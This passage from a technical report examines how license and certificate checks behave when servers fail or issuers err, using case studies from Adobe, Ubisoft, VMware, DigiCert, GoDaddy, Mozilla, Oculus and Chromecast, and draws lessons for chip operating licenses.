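Apple later promised "strong protections against server failure". The basic remedy is to limit the wait for the server to a short time, after which the program treats the lack of a reply as a failed check. Another is to open the application first and check in the background, at the risk of briefly running something that Apple has revoked. Testing only with the network cable unplugged would not have revealed the fault, because the Macs handled that case correctly.

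### Why a check cannot always fail open

The Mac owners' workaround also illustrates the main objection to failing open. Owners who blocked Apple's server could use their applications again, but they also turned off the check for revoked software. This was harmless for honest users during the outage, but a check meant to restrain a machine's owner fails if the owner can disable it by unplugging a network cable.

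When a browser connects to a website, it can ask the issuer of the site's certificate whether the certificate has been revoked. Most browsers that did this used "soft-fail" checks, which means they connected anyway if no answer came. Adam Langley, a Google engineer who worked on Chrome, argued in *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012) that these checks were close to useless. An attacker must usually control the victim's network connection to exploit a stolen certificate, and can then also block the browser's request to the issuer.

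Langley also rejected the alternative, which is to "hard-fail" by refusing the connection when no answer arrives. Hotel and airport networks often block everything until the user signs in, and the sign-in page may itself need a certificate check, so hard-failing could keep the user from signing in at all. It would also make each issuer's server a single point of failure for all the websites that used it, and an attractive target for anyone who wanted to take them offline.

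Both halves of the argument apply to operating licenses, and the first half is stronger there. A browser's user normally wants the check to work, so an attacker has to get between the browser and the server. The holder of a smuggled chip wants the check to fail and already controls the network connection. The chip cannot distinguish an outage at the issuer from a cable the holder has unplugged, because in both cases no new license arrives. If the chip keeps running indefinitely without one, the license requirement stops nobody who is determined to evade the rules.

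Some evidence can narrow down the cause. For example, a chip might receive signed statements from a second server confirming that the issuer is down. But the owner can block those statements too, so a lack of messages does not prove that the owner is honest.

### Tolerance with a limit

This argument rules out letting equipment run indefinitely after a failed check, but it does not rule out a grace period. A verifier can let equipment run without a response for a fixed period and then block it, as some license servers already do for customers who go offline.

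A tolerance period adds to the reserve, *R*, in the earlier formula. *R* is also the most use an owner can still get from a chip after deliberately disconnecting it. If someone smuggles 10,000 chips with thirty days in reserve, the chips can run for up to 300,000 chip-days in total before they stop, whereas chips that failed open without limit would provide 3.65 million chip-days every year.

A regulator would therefore want a reserve that is longer than almost any plausible repair but too short for an evader to do much harm. These requirements may conflict. If a dangerous computation takes two weeks and a bad outage lasts three, no reserve length meets both. The calculation also assumes that the owner cannot turn back the clock or reset the counter, since either would let the owner extend the reserve indefinitely.

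Langley proposed two ways to limit how long blocking would help an attacker. In *Revocation doesn't work* (2011), he suggested certificates that last only a few days, so that a stolen certificate would soon expire even if the thief blocked every message from the issuer. His 2012 article announced that Chrome would instead receive lists of revoked certificates with its software updates. An attacker would then have to block the updates continuously from the time of the revocation, not just during the attack. Let's Encrypt, a large nonprofit issuer, has since adopted the first idea by offering certificates that last about six days. These leave less time to fix a failed renewal, so they shift some of the risk from the victims of stolen keys to the owners of honest websites.

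BIND, a widely used domain name resolver, also limits how long a manual DNSSEC exemption lasts. The exemption ends after an hour by default and a week at most, so an operator who forgets about it doesn't leave a domain unprotected forever.

Resolvers can also keep using stored answers for a while after they would normally discard them. *Serving Stale Data to Improve DNS Resiliency* (Lawrence and colleagues, 2020) suggests a maximum of one to three days. During the German outage, every new signature from DENIC was bad. Cloudflare's resolver rejected the faulty data and kept using its stored answers, and the number of successful answers stayed fairly stable.

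A license verifier could likewise discard a faulty renewal and let the old license run down. If it instead treated a bad signature as evidence of tampering and halted immediately, one mistake by the issuer could stop every chip that received the faulty license, however much of its old license remained. Discarding the faulty renewal protects only chips that already hold a usable license. Similarly, when someone requested a .de name that Cloudflare's resolver had not stored, the resolver had no old answer to return, and the request failed until engineers intervened.

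## License servers and issuers that failed their own customers

Cloudflare's resolver could fall back on stored answers when DENIC's signatures were faulty, but customers of a license server often have no such option. The organization that grants permission can fail them in three ways:

- it gives no answer, usually because a server is down;
- it gives a wrong answer, and the verifier turns away someone who has paid;
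- it closes, or cancels a large number of permissions at once.

If a license server stops responding, a device can rely on its stored permission until the server comes back. An incorrect response or a cancellation is harder to handle because it may override that permission.

### No answer: Adobe and Ubisoft

On May 14, 2014, Adobe customers could not log in to their accounts. A year earlier, Adobe had stopped selling boxed copies of its design programs and moved to a subscription called Creative Cloud, which had more than a million subscribers at the time of the outage. According to The Register's *Graphics pros left hanging as Adobe Creative Cloud outage nears 24 hours* (2014), the outage lasted roughly 27 hours and also stopped file syncing, downloads, purchases and the management of company accounts. Adobe said the login services had failed during routine database maintenance, according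 to TNW's *Adobe says day-long Creative Cloud outage was not a security issue* (2014).

Programs that customers had already installed should have kept working. Techdirt's *Destructive DRM Strikes Again* (2014) recounts that when Adobe introduced the subscriptions, it told the magazine MacUser that a program needed to contact the server only every 30 days and would run for 99 days without a connection. Under the loss formula, the expected loss for people with installed programs was zero, because the reserve was at least 99 days and the repair took little more than one day.

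Adobe's spokesperson told TNW that the Creative Cloud outage had not affected most users who had logged in beforehand. BBC's *Adobe apologises for global Creative Cloud failure* also reported that people using downloaded software offline had no trouble. In a video makers' forum thread, *Creative Cloud Login Issues* (Clark, 2014), one user could still run the programs and had lost only syncing.

Techdirt quotes a photographer who could not use Photoshop because she could not sign in, and a user who asked why an outage of Adobe's login system had disabled all his Creative Cloud programs. Adobe's support account told another customer that his programs should start without contacting the server, but they didn't, and many other customers had the same problem.

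Adobe does not appear to have explained why. Some of these customers may have signed out, been opening a program for the first time, or been due for the 30-day check. If those checks were spread evenly over the month, about 4 percent of subscribers, or some 40,000 people, would have been due for one during the 27-hour outage. But the 99 days were supposed to cover a missed check. The programs may also have handled a missing connection correctly but a failed login badly, much as Macs coped with an unplugged cable but not with Apple's slow server.

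Whatever the cause, some customers who were supposed to have a reserve of 99 days had none. Adobe evidently knew this could happen, because during the outage an employee in the forum thread linked to a help page for people who could not start their programs. Adobe took the page down when the outage ended.

Adobe still offers a similar reserve. According to Adobe's *Internet connectivity, offline grace period, and reminders*, the program prompts annual subscribers to connect after 30 days offline, repeats the prompt daily from day 99, and allows one last launch after day 129. Monthly subscribers get a shorter grace period. The daily reminders are a sensible addition, since RIPE NCC used up its whole reserve without anyone noticing that renewals had stopped.

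The same page warns that installed programs may fail to open offline on one version of macOS if the owner has turned off an Adobe helper program that normally starts with the computer. A program can therefore fail to open even though its stored permission is intact, because the software that reads the permission is not running. New customers have no stored permission yet. Adobe's *Why are some services not working within my Creative Cloud app?* says they can download a program during an outage but may have to wait for the service to return before opening it for the first time.

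In March 2010, the French games publisher Ubisoft released the PC versions of Assassin's Creed II and Silent Hunter 5 with an anti-piracy scheme that required a constant internet connection and halted the game if the connection broke. On March 7, attackers flooded the license servers with traffic, and some customers could not play for roughly seven hours, according to Shacknews' *Ubisoft DRM Issues Leave Games Temporarily Unplayable for Some*.

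Ubisoft first blamed "exceptional demand", the trade publication Game Developer reported, and confirmed the attack the next day. It also said, in a statement quoted by The Escapist, that 95 percent of players had noticed nothing. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing whom Ubisoft counted as a player. If it counted everyone who owned one of the games, most of the 95 percent may not have tried to play that day, and the failure rate among those who did could have been far higher. TechRadar's *Ubisoft apologises after DRM server fail* reported that thousands of people were locked out.

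Ubisoft customers who were already playing could continue, even though the games were supposed to halt without a connection. The attack apparently blocked new logins but not existing connections, which is consistent with Yam's *Ubisoft Revive DRM Servers After DDoS Attack*. As at Adobe, customers who had permission before the failure did better than those who needed it afterward, but at Ubisoft the permission ended when the player closed the game.

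The attackers soon came back. Ubisoft said of the second attack that both games were still withstanding attempts to crack them. If so, the scheme was stopping pirates, but it had also given outsiders an easy way to keep paying customers from playing. The attackers only had to keep one group of servers too busy to answer, which did not require forging a license or breaking any encryption.

By September 2012, Ubisoft had changed its approach. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *Ubisoft On DRM, Piracy And PC Games* (2012), Ubisoft representative Perotti said that Assassin's Creed III would need a single online activation, after which the single-player game would work offline. Customers could activate it on as many machines as they liked. Once they had activated the game, honest customers could keep playing offline through a server outage of any length. The publisher could also no longer withdraw permission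 from anyone who stayed offline, which is a loss of control that a games company can accept.

### Wrong answers: Microsoft, VMware and Google

Windows Genuine Advantage was Microsoft's program for detecting pirated copies of Windows. From the afternoon of August 24, 2007, until late the next morning, its servers misidentified some legitimate copies as not genuine. Affected computers running Windows Vista lost certain features, including the translucent Aero interface, but still worked.

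Alex Kochis, who managed the program, gave Microsoft's explanation on its blog a few days later. Staff had accidentally sent unfinished software to the live servers, which had not yet received a related change to the encryption of product keys, so the servers declined valid requests. Microsoft rolled back the software, and within half an hour the servers that activate new copies of Windows were working again. The rollback did not fix the servers that check copies already in use, which returned wrong results until Saturday.

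Kochis objected to calling this an outage. Microsoft had designed the system to treat a copy of Windows as genuine whenever the servers were unavailable, so if they had all gone down that Friday, no customer's copy would have been flagged as pirated. The customers' computers followed their rules by checking with Microsoft's servers and accepting the reply. Signing the reply would not have prevented the error, because the reply really did come from Microsoft.

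Kochis put the number of affected computers at fewer than 12,000, a tiny share of the world's Windows machines. The fault lasted less than a day, and only computers that requested a check during that time could receive a wrong answer. A computer stores a refusal just as it stores a permission, so the owners of affected computers had to repeat the check after the servers were repaired.

VMware's failure a year later did not involve a license server. Its ESX software divides one physical computer into many virtual machines, each of which runs as if it were a separate computer, and companies used it to run much of their data-center software. On August 12, 2008, customers who had installed a recent version, ESX 3.5 Update 2, could not turn on a virtual machine. The software reported that the product had expired, even when the customer had a valid license.

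VMware's chief executive, Paul Maritz, explained in a letter to customers that test versions of the update had contained code that made them expire, so that nobody would keep using them after the finished version came out. VMware forgot to disable this code before the release and did not find the mistake in its quality checks. The software expired when each computer's clock reached August 12, so customers in Australia and Asia had the problem before those in America.

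Virtual machines that were already running kept running, so a customer who changed nothing that day might not have noticed the problem. But customers could not restart a virtual machine they had shut down, wake one they had suspended, or move a running one to another computer. If a physical computer broke down, its virtual machines could not restart on a spare that had the same update. Engineers rely on moving virtual machines to empty a computer before they repair its software, so the fault also made repairs harder.

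VMware issued a patch within about a day. In the meantime, administrators could set the host computer's clock back to a date before August 12, because the check relied on a clock the owner controlled. Changing the clock also risked giving the wrong time to any virtual machine that took its time from the host.

Unlike the Ericsson certificate, VMware's code was a small-scale operating license. It was meant to stop unauthorized software on a set date. The mechanism worked, but it stopped software that customers were entitled to run.

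Google's outage of June 12, 2025, is harder to classify. A system called Service Control decides whether each request to Google Cloud, the company's computing service for other businesses, is authorized and within the customer's usage limits. According to Google's incident report, engineers had added a new usage check on May 29 that could not handle blank fields. Nobody noticed because no policy in use at the time triggered the new code.

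On June 12, somebody entered a policy that contained blank fields. Google's databases copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed in every region. It restarted, read the same policy and crashed again. Requests to Google Cloud and many of Google's own products failed, although virtual machines that customers had already started were unaffected, as in the VMware case.

Service Control gave no answer rather than a wrong one, but the failure began with a wrong instruction. Having servers in many regions did not help, because the system accepted the instruction as genuine and distributed it everywhere. Google normally introduces new code region by region to limit the damage from mistakes. It had done this with the code involved, but not with the policy that triggered it.

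Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes and had switched off the faulty check everywhere about 40 minutes after the outage began. Most regions recovered soon afterward, but in the large region in Iowa so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all needed. Full recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. O2 had avoided a similar rush by restoring its network in phases. Google's status page was also down, so customers waited about an hour for the first official notice.

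In its report, Google promised to divide Service Control into separate parts that fail open, so that requests can still go through when one check breaks. This is reasonable for usage limits, since a few hours of excess use cost Google little. Failing open would be riskier for the check on who may read a customer's files. The change would not have helped Microsoft, because Windows Genuine Advantage already failed open and its servers never stopped responding.

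### Closures and bulk cancellations

The US federal government partly shut down from December 22, 2018, to January 25, 2019. By January 10, the British internet company Netcraft had counted more than 80 expired certificates on government websites, including sites of NASA and the Justice Department, and the count later passed 130. Visitors to most of these sites could click past the browser's warning. They could not reach one Justice Department site at all, because the department had adopted a stricter security setting that makes browsers refuse any insecure connection to its addresses.

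The Justice Department's certificate expired on December 17, five days before the shutdown, so the shutdown explains at most why nobody replaced it. The issuers were private companies that stayed open throughout, but their government customers had furloughed the employees who would have renewed the certificates. The case is still relevant to issuers, because a government office that issues licenses could lose its staff in the same way.

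The harm from such a closure depends on how long each credential lasts. If renewals are manual and end dates are spread evenly through the year, about 5 percent of two-year credentials would expire during a 35-day closure, along with 39 percent of 90-day credentials and all 30-day credentials. Automatic renewal would prevent most of these lapses, provided that the renewal machines keep running without staff.

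The Indian company eMudhra left the website-certificate market in October 2026. Mozilla Bugzilla's *eMudhra* records its disclosure that somebody had compromised private keys belonging to its intermediate certificates, the middle links in a certificate chain. The company then announced that it would stop issuing certificates for websites worldwide. Slashdot's *As eMudhra Exits Cert Business, Users Face New PKI Trust Decisions* (2026) quotes its plan to give customers free replacements from another issuer, Sectigo, and to keep its revocation services running until every certificate had expired or been replaced.

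This orderly closure was possible because websites can choose among many issuers whose certificates browsers accept, whereas customers of a sole issuer would have no other issuer to move to. Even with many issuers available, the security executive Yash Kadakia warned in the same article that customers might regret a hasty choice and have to move twice.

Bulk cancellations are more common, and they often begin with a mistake that has not yet hurt anyone. Issuers and browser makers jointly write the rules for website certificates, known as the Baseline Requirements. An issuer that breaks these rules when creating a certificate must revoke it within 24 hours or five days, depending on the mistake. Browser makers can stop trusting an issuer that ignores this requirement, which would eventually make all its certificates useless. After a mistake, the issuer must therefore choose between disrupting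 its customers and risking its own business.

DigiCert, one of the largest issuers, faced this choice in July 2024. Before it issues a certificate, it has to confirm that the customer controls the website's domain. In one method, the customer adds a random code to the domain's records and DigiCert looks it up (DigiCert, 2024). The rules required an underscore before the code in some cases, but one of DigiCert's systems had been leaving it out. Nobody at the company noticed until an outsider reported the problem.

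DigiCert told customers that the risk from the missing underscore was practically negligible, but a participant in the public discussion of the company's incident report (Rowley, *DigiCert*) disagreed. Some services let anyone create a name under the service's own domain, but reserve names that begin with an underscore. Without the underscore, an attacker could register the random code as an ordinary name and might then obtain a certificate for the service's whole domain. The objection is convincing for those services, though they can account for only a small part of the 83,267 certificates that DigiCert had to revoke. DigiCert could not tell from its records which customers had used an underscore anyway, so it had to include them all.

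The certificates belonged to 6,807 customers, and the rules allowed 24 hours. A second report, Rowley (2024), in *DigiCert*, gives the sequence of events in UTC:

1. At 22:36 on July 29, DigiCert told customers that it would revoke their certificates in 24 hours.
2. At 11:33 on July 30, it learned that a customer, Alegeus Technologies, had asked a court to stop it.
3. At 19:01, the court temporarily prohibited the revocation.
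4. At 19:52, DigiCert postponed the deadline for everyone to as late as August 3, about 120 hours after the notice.

The court order concerned one customer. DigiCert said it gave everyone more time because critical infrastructure would likely be disrupted otherwise, and in its first report it mentioned telecommunications networks, cloud services and healthcare. Many customers had not seen the warning within a day. Some thought the email was a phishing attempt, and only those who logged in to DigiCert's website saw the notice there. Most customers did not use software that replaces certificates automatically, and some who did still could not finish replacing them in 24 hours.

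DigiCert at first meant to give the extra time only to customers with exceptional circumstances. But it had kept no record of who they were, because it had been refusing all requests for delay, and many customers now reported such circumstances. Reviewing the claims took so much effort that on August 1 DigiCert extended the deadline for everyone who had not finished. It revoked the last of the website certificates on August 3.

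Google's Chrome team told DigiCert that the team had no authority to grant exceptions and that DigiCert was best placed to weigh the risks. The team later accepted that customers had faced real difficulties, but repeated its worry that late revocation was becoming routine. One participant in the discussion argued that DigiCert should have revoked everything at once and told customers afterward. This would have met the deadline and left no time for a lawsuit, but it would also have broken secure connections at an unknown number of hospitals and phone companies. The risk it would have removed had existed for years without DigiCert noticing.

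A member of the Chrome team suggested that an issuer could confirm control of a domain by several methods at the outset. If one method later proved faulty, the others would still support the certificate, and the issuer might not need to revoke it.

GoDaddy's mass revocation in October 2026 was almost five times as large and resulted purely from a paperwork error. Mozilla Bugzilla's *GoDaddy*, the company's own incident report, explains that each issuer publishes a document describing what its certificates contain. GoDaddy's certificates had different policy numbers and a different policy link from those in its document. GoDaddy corrected the document, but certificates already in use still counted as faulty because the rules require a certificate to match the document when the issuer creates it. About 98 percent of the affected certificates were the most basic type, for which GoDaddy checks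 only that the customer controls the domain.

The rules gave GoDaddy five days. It began contacting customers on October 14 and warned in advance, in its Mozilla Bugzilla report on the delay, that it would miss the deadline. The final count comes from Antipov (2026), *403 643 сертификата — в мусор*, which relays GoDaddy's October 22 update.

| Time (UTC) | Certificates revoked | Share of the total |
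|---|---|---|
| October 18, 23:45 (deadline) | 170,566 | 42% |
| October 19, 05:29 | 227,422 | 56% |
| October 22 update | 378,067, plus 25,576 that had expired | 100% of a corrected total of 403,643 |

GBC's *Government websites inaccessible following error by website security company* (2026) reported that some Gibraltar government websites were inaccessible or displayed security warnings on October 22. The government said that there had been no security breach and began installing new certificates. The same day, Etail Solutions, a software company, told customers that GoDaddy had revoked the certificate for its web application. Etail called the matter "purely a compliance issue" in its notice, which is preserved in Pingoru's *SSL Certificate for etailsolutions.com Revoked* (2026). The government and Etail were both still installing replacements eight days after GoDaddy started contacting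 its customers.

GoDaddy is one of several issuers that have failed their customers. In July 2026, HARICA, which issues certificates to universities, found that it had violated its own published policy. CESNET's *Information on HARICA Incidents* (2026) told Czech institutions that on July 25 HARICA would revoke all server certificates from a period of almost four months, the last of which had been issued five days earlier. Administrators who had just renewed certificates because of an earlier HARICA incident had to renew them again. Microsoft, which also issues certificates, made a copying error in a policy document and then missed the five-day deadline for revoking the affected certificates, according to Mozilla Bugzilla's *Microsoft PKI Services*.

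Strict enforcement is useful because browser makers cannot inspect every issuer's work, and an issuer allowed to decide which rules matter could hide serious mistakes among trivial ones. But enforcement hurt customers who had done nothing wrong, and in GoDaddy's case the revocation appears to have caused more harm than the error.

### What stored permission protects against

A reserve works well when a server does not respond, provided the reserve lasts longer than the repair takes. Most Adobe customers got through 27 hours without a login service, while Ubisoft's customers could not start a game once the server had been unresponsive for a few minutes. Adobe's reserve failed to protect some customers, which is a reason to test a reserve under realistic conditions, for example by shutting down the login service while the rest of the internet still works.

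It does not protect against wrong answers that take effect immediately. Once Microsoft's servers had wrongly flagged a computer as running pirated software, a favorable answer from a month earlier did not help. At VMware, more licenses would have made no difference, because the defect was in the verifier, which ignored the customer's license.

A temporary server fault affects fewer devices when they contact the server less often. If a server gives wrong answers for 20 hours, it will affect about 3 percent of devices that each make contact once every 30 days at random times, but more than 80 percent of devices that make contact daily. But infrequent contact conflicts with the best way to prepare for a server that stops responding, which is to renew early and often so that each device's reserve of licensed time stays nearly full.

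One way around the conflict is to let the server decline to issue the next permission but not cancel the current one. A mistaken refusal then does no more harm than no response, and the device can try again until the reserve runs out. However, the issuer can no longer stop a device immediately, as Microsoft's system and the issuers in the bulk cancellations could.

How long a reserve lasts determines whether it covers a closure. A 60-day reserve would have covered the whole of the 2018–19 shutdown, but a 30-day reserve would have run out before it ended. When an issuer leaves for good, a reserve only gives customers time to find another issuer.

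Bulk cancellation is different because it is meant to end permissions that customers have already stored. The notice period then serves as the reserve, and it has to be longer than the time customers need to install a replacement. DigiCert's experience suggests that one day is too short for most organizations. DigiCert finished within five days, but at GoDaddy more than half of the certificates were still awaiting revocation after five days.

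## Why some expired credentials are hard to replace

To test premise 4 of the reliability argument, that recovery can be slow, it helps to split the repair time *D* in the loss formula into four parts:

*D* = time to find the cause + time to prepare a replacement + time to deliver it + time to restart.

Delivery is especially difficult when the repair has to travel through the system that has stopped.

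### How Mozilla repaired Firefox

On May 4, 2019, most add-ons for the Firefox browser stopped working. Add-ons are small programs, mostly from outside developers, that do things like block ads or manage tabs. Mooney's *Add-ons Incident Retrospective Summary* estimates that 40 to 50 percent of Firefox users had add-ons installed. Since 2015, Firefox had required every add-on to carry a signature from Mozilla, the browser's maker, because malicious add-ons had become a serious problem.

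Mozilla's *Technical Details on the Recent Firefox Add-on Outage* (2019) describes a chain of three certificates:

- a root certificate, which comes with Firefox and whose private key Mozilla keeps offline in a secure device;
- an intermediate certificate, which Mozilla replaces every few years and uses for everyday signing;
- a separate certificate for each add-on, which travels inside the add-on's file with a copy of the intermediate.

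Nearly all of the more than 15,000 add-ons shared one intermediate certificate, and it expired that night.

Mozilla had known for two years when its intermediate certificate would expire. Saint-Andre and Miller (2019), in *Firefox Add-On Outage Technical Report*, found that it had even generated a replacement. But the team that ran the signing servers believed that Firefox ignored expiration dates. They were partly right, because after an earlier outage Mozilla had turned off the date check for each add-on's own certificate, but not for the intermediate. Nobody had tested Firefox with the clock set to a future date.

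Firefox checks add-ons about every 24 hours, at a different time for each user, so users did not all lose their add-ons at once. In effect, each browser had a reserve of between zero and 24 hours. If the checks were evenly distributed and the repair reached every browser 15 hours after the expiry, which roughly fits Mozilla's timings, about 63 percent of browsers with add-ons would have failed a check by then. The average browser with add-ons would have lost them for 4.7 hours, compared with 15 hours if all had failed immediately.

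The staggering also gave Mozilla an early warning, which RIPE NCC had lacked. Mozilla knew about the problem by about 1 a.m. UTC, at most an hour or so after the expiry, when most users' add-ons were still running. About six hours after the expiry, according to Mooney, it sent out a change that postponed the regular checks to protect users who had not yet failed one.

Mozilla decided against signing every add-on again under a new certificate, which would have been a permanent repair, because its signing service was too slow for so many add-ons and users would have had to update those from other websites by hand. Its engineers instead worked on two other repairs at once and chose the second. The first was a new version of Firefox that would check certificates against a different date. The second was to give Firefox a new intermediate certificate with the same name and public key as the old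 one but a later end date.

This worked because Firefox tries both the certificates inside an add-on and others it has stored until it finds a valid chain. Since the key had not changed, the new intermediate matched the signatures on the add-ons' existing certificates, and the add-ons passed the check unchanged.

The engineers still had to get the new certificate into millions of browsers. Mozilla's fastest channel, Normandy, delivered its changes as add-ons, but Firefox was rejecting add-ons signed with the expired certificate. The engineers therefore signed the repair add-on with the new certificate. Firefox could trace that signature back to the root certificate, so it accepted the repair while still rejecting the other add-ons.

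Mozilla released the fix less than nine hours after learning of the problem, and most users had it 6 to 12 hours later. Preparing the certificate took much of the nine hours. An engineer had to drive to the secure site where Mozilla kept the root key, the first few certificates were not quite right, and each attempt took an hour or two to test. Mozilla had also shut down its signing service as a precaution, so the team needed a workaround to sign the fix.

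### The users Mozilla's repair missed

Normandy's main purpose was to run experiments, and it reached only users who had agreed to take part and to send Mozilla usage data. Eric Rescorla, Firefox's chief technology officer, wrote that he himself had turned the experiments off. The repair also missed Firefox on Android, some versions of Firefox that other organizations had packaged, and very old versions. It could not get through workplace proxies that decrypt web traffic for inspection, because Firefox's installation system accepts only certain keys for its connections as a security measure.

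Mozilla had another update channel that did not depend on data sharing, but browsers contacted it only every 12 hours, compared with every six for Normandy. Mozilla's *Add-Ons Outage Post-Mortem Result* (2019) defends choosing Normandy on the grounds that so many users were waiting. Some users turned on data sharing just to get the repair, so Mozilla received data it did not want. To remove it, Mozilla deleted a week's worth of usage data for all desktop users.

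Within 48 hours, Mozilla released new versions of Firefox for people Normandy hadn't reached. It eventually issued eight versions of the repair add-on and six Firefox releases. Some were for older versions of Firefox, and others corrected mistakes in earlier repairs, which Mozilla had tested less thoroughly than it wanted because too few testers were available. People using certain older versions had to install a repair extension themselves. The last repair came out on May 24, 20 days after the expiry.

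Some users also lost data stored by their add-ons, including one that keeps a person's online accounts separate. The loss formula leaves out this harm because it counts only the time a device is out of use.

### The Oculus updater that could not update itself

The Rift, a virtual-reality headset made by Facebook's subsidiary Oculus, needs software on a Windows computer to work. On March 7, 2018, the certificate used to sign one of the software's files expired. Many owners could no longer open the Oculus app, so they couldn't use their headsets, even though the hardware was undamaged.

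Oculus could prepare a corrected file, but the expired certificate "blocks our standard software update path", the company said in a statement quoted by Sophos News (2018). The software could not connect to Oculus's servers to download the patch, according to bit-tech's *Oculus VR apologises for certificate gaffe*. Oculus therefore had to ask its customers to install the fix themselves, whereas Mozilla had found a working channel for its repair.

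According to Tom's Hardware's *How To Patch Your Oculus Rift* (2018), owners had to download a patch from the Oculus website, run it and click a repair button. If antivirus software interfered, they were told to turn it off. The app then opened and offered a normal update with a newly signed certificate. Owners who could still open the app could get the update automatically. Oculus apologized and gave $15 in store credit to everyone who had used a Rift since February 1.

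Repairing one headset by hand is tolerable, but at ten minutes each, repairing 10,000 machines would take almost 1,700 hours unless their operator had a separate way to send them commands. Owners also have to hear about a manual repair, and an instruction to download a file and disable antivirus software looks much like an attack.

The Oculus Rift's expired certificate dated from 2015, before the Rift went on sale, according to a Reddit user cited in PCWorld's *Oculus Rifts worldwide temporarily break due an expired certificate*. Owners could make Windows accept the certificate again by setting their computer's clock to a date before March 7. Setting the clock back had also worked for VMware's faulty update.

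Saint-Andre and Miller ask whether it should be enough for Firefox that the certificate was valid when the developer signed the software. The same question applies to the Rift. Under that rule, an expired certificate could not be used to sign new software, but existing software would keep working. The verifier would need reliable evidence of the signing date, since a thief with an old key could otherwise backdate a signature. The rule would defeat the purpose of an operating license, which is meant to stop the chip from working after the license expires.

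### A ten-year certificate inside the Chromecast

The Chromecast is a small Google device that plays internet video on a television and is controlled from a phone or computer. In March 2025, second-generation Chromecasts and a related music player, Chromecast Audio, stopped working around the world. Phones and computers displayed a message that the device was "untrusted", possibly because of outdated firmware.

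Google's apps check whether a Chromecast is genuine before they communicate with it. Android Authority's *Here's how you can fix Chromecast authentication errors before Google does* (2025) reports that a Reddit user, tchebb, found that an intermediate certificate in the device's chain had expired after ten years. The device still had its key and could play video, but the app would not connect to it. The check ran on the owner's phone or computer, while the expired credential belonged to the Chromecast.

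First-generation Chromecasts kept working because their intermediate certificate was valid for 20 years. According to tchebb, Chromium, the basis of Google's Chrome browser, did not check the end dates of Chromecast certificates until 2016. Whoever chose the ten-year period may have assumed that it would never matter. If so, the developers who later made the check stricter gave the devices with ten-year certificates an effective end date after customers had bought them.

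Google could repair either the devices or the apps. Tchebb expected that repairing the apps would require Google to coordinate new versions of Chrome, the Google Home app and the software that supports Google's services on Android. Outside developers' iPhone apps might have taken even longer. Google started with the devices instead, so it did not have to wait for every app to change. New firmware moved the devices to a new Google-owned certificate issuer, according to PhoneArena's *Is your Chromecast still dead after last week's outage?* (2025).

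Google (2025) began sending out the firmware on March 13 and expected it to reach everyone the next day, five days after the expiry. But a Chromecast had to be online to receive it, and some owners had already restored their devices to factory settings in the hope of fixing the problem. These owners were stuck:

1. The reset erased the device's Wi-Fi settings.
2. To reconnect it, the owner had to use the Google Home app.
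3. The app checked the device's certificates, found the expired one and refused to continue.
4. The Chromecast therefore stayed offline and could not download the firmware that would have repaired it.

Google warned people not to reset their devices, but many already had. One owner complained on Google's support forum that the company's troubleshooting guide had recommended a reset.

For owners who had reset their devices, Google had to change the app. The new version began to appear on March 17, and Google said it would reach all users on March 20, 11 days after the certificate expired. In the meantime, some owners got through setup by changing the date on their phones, but one reported that the Chromecast connected and would not play anything. Android users could also turn on a hidden setting that skipped the check for genuine devices, which let them play video again.

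The Chromecast is the closest of these cases to a credential fixed in hardware, because each device left the factory with a certificate chain that Google expected to last for years. Google could still repair it because both the device and the app accepted new software. If the chain had been in permanent memory, Google could have changed only the apps. If the apps had been unchangeable too, the only options left would have been replacing the device or tampering with the clock.

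### Sixty-seven hours at Microsoft

Microsoft 365 provides businesses with email, file storage, video meetings and other services. A 2026 outage lasted about 67 hours, from 14:56 UTC on August 31 to 10:00 UTC on September 3, according to Suped's *Microsoft 365 outage disrupts Exchange Online mail flow* (2026). It started with email and spread to file storage, Teams meetings, security tools and the Copilot AI assistant. All of these depended on a shared system for authentication, the process by which users and programs prove who they are.

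ITPro's *The Microsoft 365 outage explained* (2026) quotes Microsoft blaming a "core authentication configuration". Born's Tech and Windows World's *EX1464935* (2026) reproduces a more specific error message, which an administrator received while trying to change a customer's account on the first day of the outage. The message identified a particular certificate as expired.

Microsoft's wording does not rule out a certificate problem. In April 2026, Microsoft's *MO1281730* (2026) used "authentication configurations" for certificates that the Chrome browser had stopped accepting. Messageware, a company that sells security software for Microsoft email servers, says Microsoft officially attributed a 2020 Teams outage to an expired certificate, but did not confirm an expired certificate as the cause in the days after the 2026 outage. Suped reports that Microsoft published a post-incident report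 in September, but that the public summary of the cause does not mention an expired certificate.

The certificate explanation is therefore plausible but unconfirmed. The error message is good evidence that some part of Microsoft's system was using an expired certificate, but another fault may have caused that. For example, a configuration fault could have prevented servers from loading a new certificate that Microsoft had already issued.

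Whatever the cause, finding the faulty component took much less time than restoring the service. Microsoft said on the evening of August 31 that it had identified the component and was testing a repair on part of its infrastructure. It then had to reapply the authentication components and restart related equipment for the repair to take effect everywhere. Basic email and search returned on September 1, and availability exceeded 99 percent on September 2, but full recovery took until the morning of September 3.

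The outage also made it harder for customers to respond. Some administrators could not sign in to the admin center, where Microsoft provides detailed information about outages, and Teams was unreliable for coordinating with colleagues. Some emails were still missing after the service recovered, because sending systems retry a delayed message only for a limited time. People had to resend any messages that had expired.

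### What makes a repair faster

Mozilla concluded from the Firefox outage that it needed a way to send urgent updates "even when — especially when — everything else is down". Even if such a channel runs on separate servers, it will fail if it checks the same expired certificate or requires the user to open the program that has stopped. An operator can test the channel in a laboratory by letting a certificate expire and then trying to deliver the replacement without changing the clock.

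An emergency channel also creates a security risk, because anyone who takes control of it can change every device it reaches. This is a reason to keep its signing key offline, as Mozilla did with its root key, although repairs then take longer because someone has to drive to the key. A company can avoid some of the delay by preparing and testing a replacement before the old certificate expires. Mozilla had already generated a replacement, but it apparently did not suit the emergency repair, since the engineers had to make another.

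The verifier must also be able to accept the replacement. Firefox could use a new intermediate certificate because it still trusted the root, but that root expired on March 14, 2025. Firefox evidently checked the root's dates, which the certificate standard does not require. In *Update Firefox to prevent add-ons issues from root certificate expiration*, Mozilla told users that they needed version 128 or later, or a sufficiently recent long-term support release, both of which contained a new root.

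Mozilla had prepared these versions in advance, and its *Root certificate will expire on 14 March* (2025) warned add-on developers four days before the deadline. People who kept Firefox up to date mostly avoided the problem, although Mozilla (2025) later found a bug that affected some older add-ons even in current versions. People with older versions had to update the whole browser. The better preparation shortened or prevented the outage for most users, but it could not fix a verifier that never received the new root.

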